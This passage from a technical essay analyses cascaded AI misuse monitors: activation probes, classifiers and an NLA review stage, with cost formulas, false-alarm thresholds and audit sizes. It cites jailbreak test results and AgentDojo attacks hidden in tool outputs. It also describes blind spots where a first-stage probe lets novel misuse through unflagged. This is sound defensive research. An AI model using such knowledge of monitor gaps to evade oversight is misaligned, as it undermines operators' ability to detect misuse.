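The cost formula reproduces the 8-fold figure. In the cascade without a probe, the first classifier costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic, so the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of a second-stage reading. With a probe, the first stage costs almost nothing and the average is 0.055, which is 7.9 times lower.

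Of the 40-fold saving, the cascade itself accounts for 18-fold, because it escalates only 5.5% of traffic. The rest comes from a newer classifier and a more efficient pipeline. An operator who puts a probe in front of an existing classifier, with the same escalation rate, should expect a saving closer to 18-fold.

Anthropic also estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.0's traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation of classifiers. The percentage would be higher for a model that takes less compute to run, because the second-stage classifier uses the same amount of compute whichever model it protects.

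The evidence that the probe improved anything besides compute is weaker. The first generation refused 0.38% of production traffic, but the version in the table had already cut that to 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused slightly less than the final system. Attackers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts against the final system, compared with five in 569,000 against the cascade without a probe. One jailbreak is too few to show that the final system is harder to break.

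There is better evidence that a probe and a separate classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak tests, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone or using a pair of classifiers.

A probe that scores an answer while the model is still writing it also needs special training, because each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful answer may open harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards "unsure". Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and give the highest-scoring tokens the most weight in training. This penalises confident false alarms heavily but adds almost no penalty for a low score on a harmless opening.

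### Escalating the uncertain cases

Anthropic's probe escalates every exchange that scores above a threshold. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) instead escalated the cases their probe was least certain about. The probe read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained it on synthetic conversations and tested it on six outside datasets.

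They ranked the test cases by the probe's score, sent those closest to the median to a second language model, and averaged its score with the probe's. For the other cases, they kept the probe's score. When the second model was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, sending it 40% of the cases gave the same average AUC as running it on all of them. In general, the combination performed as well as a language-model monitor at a third to a half of the cost. This saving is relative to running that monitor on every case, not to the cost of serving the 70-billion-parameter model.

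Combining the probe with a second model helped even when that model scored lower than the probe, as a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B did. The two together scored higher than either alone. The exception was the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The cascade came close to its best score at a fraction of the cost but did not beat it.

This saving is much smaller than Anthropic's because the second model still read 40% of cases. The rule for choosing those cases also suits the test better than it would suit a live service. Half of the test cases were high-stakes, so the median case fell near the boundary between high-stakes cases and the rest. In real traffic with few dangerous requests, the median exchange is harmless, and the rule would waste the second model on similar exchanges. An operator would instead have to centre the uncertain range on the alarm threshold.

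McKenzie and colleagues also show why a probe may need a second stage. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. The probe caught far more at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, and they suggest a first filter could tolerate such rates. But by the cost formula, rates that high would limit the saving to between 2.5-fold and 5-fold.

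### Choosing the alarm threshold

An operator can set the threshold by first choosing a false-alarm budget, which is the largest share of harmless cases it is willing to flag. Gao describes how to do this with harmless examples that played no part in training the probe. In the simplest version, the threshold is the highest score among those examples. If there are m independent examples, the chance that more than a share α of future harmless cases will score above it is at most (1 − α)^m. Keeping that chance to 5% requires

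m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α),

which is 59 examples for a 5% budget and 29 for a 10% budget. With more examples, the operator can use a lower threshold and catch more attacks. Gao had 100 harmless examples in one test, which was enough to use the second-highest score for the 5% budget and the fifth-highest for the 10% budget.

Lower limits on false alarms require far more examples. By the same formula, a first stage that escalates at most 5.5% of harmless traffic needs 53 examples, while a system that refuses at most 0.05% needs about 6,000. The examples must be harmless exchanges like the ones the service will receive.

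One of Gao's tests, on agents working in customer-management software, had only 23 independent harmless examples. That is too few for even a 10% false-alarm budget, because the lowest the formula allows with 23 examples is about 12%. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor had a false-alarm rate of zero only because it never raised an alarm. The probe had an AUC of 0.87, so an operator who looked only at that score might have thought it was ready to use.

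The examples must also match the unit the operator acts on. If a monitor checks an agent at ten steps of a task, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. To control false alarms per task, the operator should take the highest score within each harmless task and count the task as one example.

A threshold set on enough examples can still give more false alarms than intended on new traffic. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the results of an agent's tools, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20%. Gao calculates that chance alone would very rarely produce so large an excess, so the test cases probably differed from the ones used to set the threshold. In a cascade, doubling the false alarms at the first stage also doubles the bill for the second, so a rising escalation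 rate is an early sign that the threshold needs resetting.

A monitor can also meet its budget but catch no attacks. Another probe on the same benchmark had an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold for a 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack. An operator therefore also needs harmful examples to measure how many attacks the monitor catches at the threshold it will use.

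### Blocking an answer or reviewing it later

A monitor that can block an answer has to finish its check while the user waits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes such a monitor for Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in that family. Classifiers read the model's activations as it generates an answer. If they detect signs of harmful content, the server stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the exchange. The server then either blocks the answer or resumes sending it.

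A fast classifier also checks every conversation for biological or cybersecurity topics and passes any it flags to a reasoning model. In deliberately difficult tests, the complete system caught 94.8% of harmful biology examples and 80.6% of harmful cybersecurity examples. These rates don't measure how often the system pauses harmless answers.

These pauses barely show in the average delay, because a half-second pause on 5.5% of answers adds only 28 milliseconds to it. A paused request also keeps its KV cache in GPU memory, so many simultaneous pauses could slow down other users.

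Mistaken blocks are a bigger problem for users. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the extra checks for its Astra model may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks by agents. If the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

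Reviewing exchanges later avoids these delays. The operator can collect suspicious exchanges and process them in large batches on GPUs that would otherwise be idle. This affects users only through the price of the service or if the operator wrongly restricts their account. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks, in addition to the ones that block answers immediately. OpenAI passes accounts that reach certain risk levels to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person.

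The drawback of later review is that the user already has the answer. How much this matters depends on the threat. OpenAI expects that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need repeated help over many steps, so closing the account after the first few steps could still prevent the harm. Later review does much less against an attacker who needs only one answer.

### A cascade that ends with an NLA

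A decoder-based reader is too slow to block most answers, but it could form a third stage that reviews exchanges afterwards. The average cost is then

C = c₁ + e₁c₂ + e₂c₃,

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of all exchanges that reach the second and third stages.

Anthropic's system flags 0.05% of exchanges. Suppose the operator passes these to an NLA, which explains 50 tokens from each exchange and writes 500 tokens per explanation. The NLA would then write 25,000 tokens per flagged exchange, or 12.5 tokens per exchange averaged over all traffic. If answers average 1,000 tokens, this adds 1.25% to the number of tokens generated.

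The table gives rough estimates of monitoring compute as percentages of the compute needed to serve one exchange. They are based on the assumptions that the NLA is as large as the served model, that serving an exchange takes about as much compute as generating 1,000 tokens, and that the first two stages together add 1%, as in Anthropic's estimate.

| Stage | Share of exchanges | Cost when it runs | Average cost |
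|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Classifier | 5.5% | 18% | 1% |
| NLA | 0.05% | 2,500% | 1.25% |

The classifier between the probe and the NLA keeps running costs down by reducing the number of exchanges the NLA reads. If the probe passed its 5.5% directly to the NLA, the NLA would write an average of 1,375 tokens per exchange, more than the answer itself. The cost also rises with the share of exchanges flagged for the NLA. If that share rose from 0.05% to 0.5%, for example during a wave of attacks, the NLA would add 12.5% instead of 1.25%. Because this stage doesn't delay answers, the operator can limit how many exchanges the NLA reads each day and queue the rest.

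The table leaves out the cost of reading the explanations. Grading them with a language model as large as the NLA would roughly double the cost of the last stage, to 2.5%.

### What the first stage misses

A cascade can't catch an attack that the first monitor fails to escalate, however good the later monitors are. The operator can reduce this risk by lowering the first monitor's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues did this in their cascade of two language models, so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of known attacks. This works for attacks similar to the known ones, but a probe used as the first monitor may give a new kind of misuse the same low score as ordinary traffic. A later NLA would then never run on that misuse, even if it could have described it.

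Random audits are a partial answer, in which the operator sends a small random sample of unflagged exchanges to a later stage so that every exchange has some chance of a closer look. Using the NLA to audit another 0.05% of exchanges would add a further 1.25% to the cost of the service. For a service with a million exchanges a day, that sample would be 500 exchanges a day. If one unflagged exchange in 10,000 were harmful, the sample would include a harmful one about every 20 days, and 50 explanations might still fail to reveal the harm.

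Auditing with the classifier is much cheaper. Running it on a random 1% of exchanges would add about 0.18% to the cost of the service and cover 10,000 exchanges a day, about one of them harmful. But the classifier would detect only the kinds of harm it was trained on. An operator could use it to measure how many familiar attacks the probe misses, and keep the NLA audits for unfamiliar ones.

Gao's formula for the number of harmless examples also gives the required audit size. To be 95% confident that fewer than one unflagged exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the operator would have to audit about 30,000 at random and find no harmful ones. At the rates above, that would take the classifier three days and the NLA two months. If the auditing monitor recognised only a third of the harmful exchanges it read, the operator would have to audit about 90,000 without finding a harmful one, which would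 take the NLA six months.

When an audit finds a missed attack, the operator can collect similar examples and train a new probe to screen all later traffic for them.
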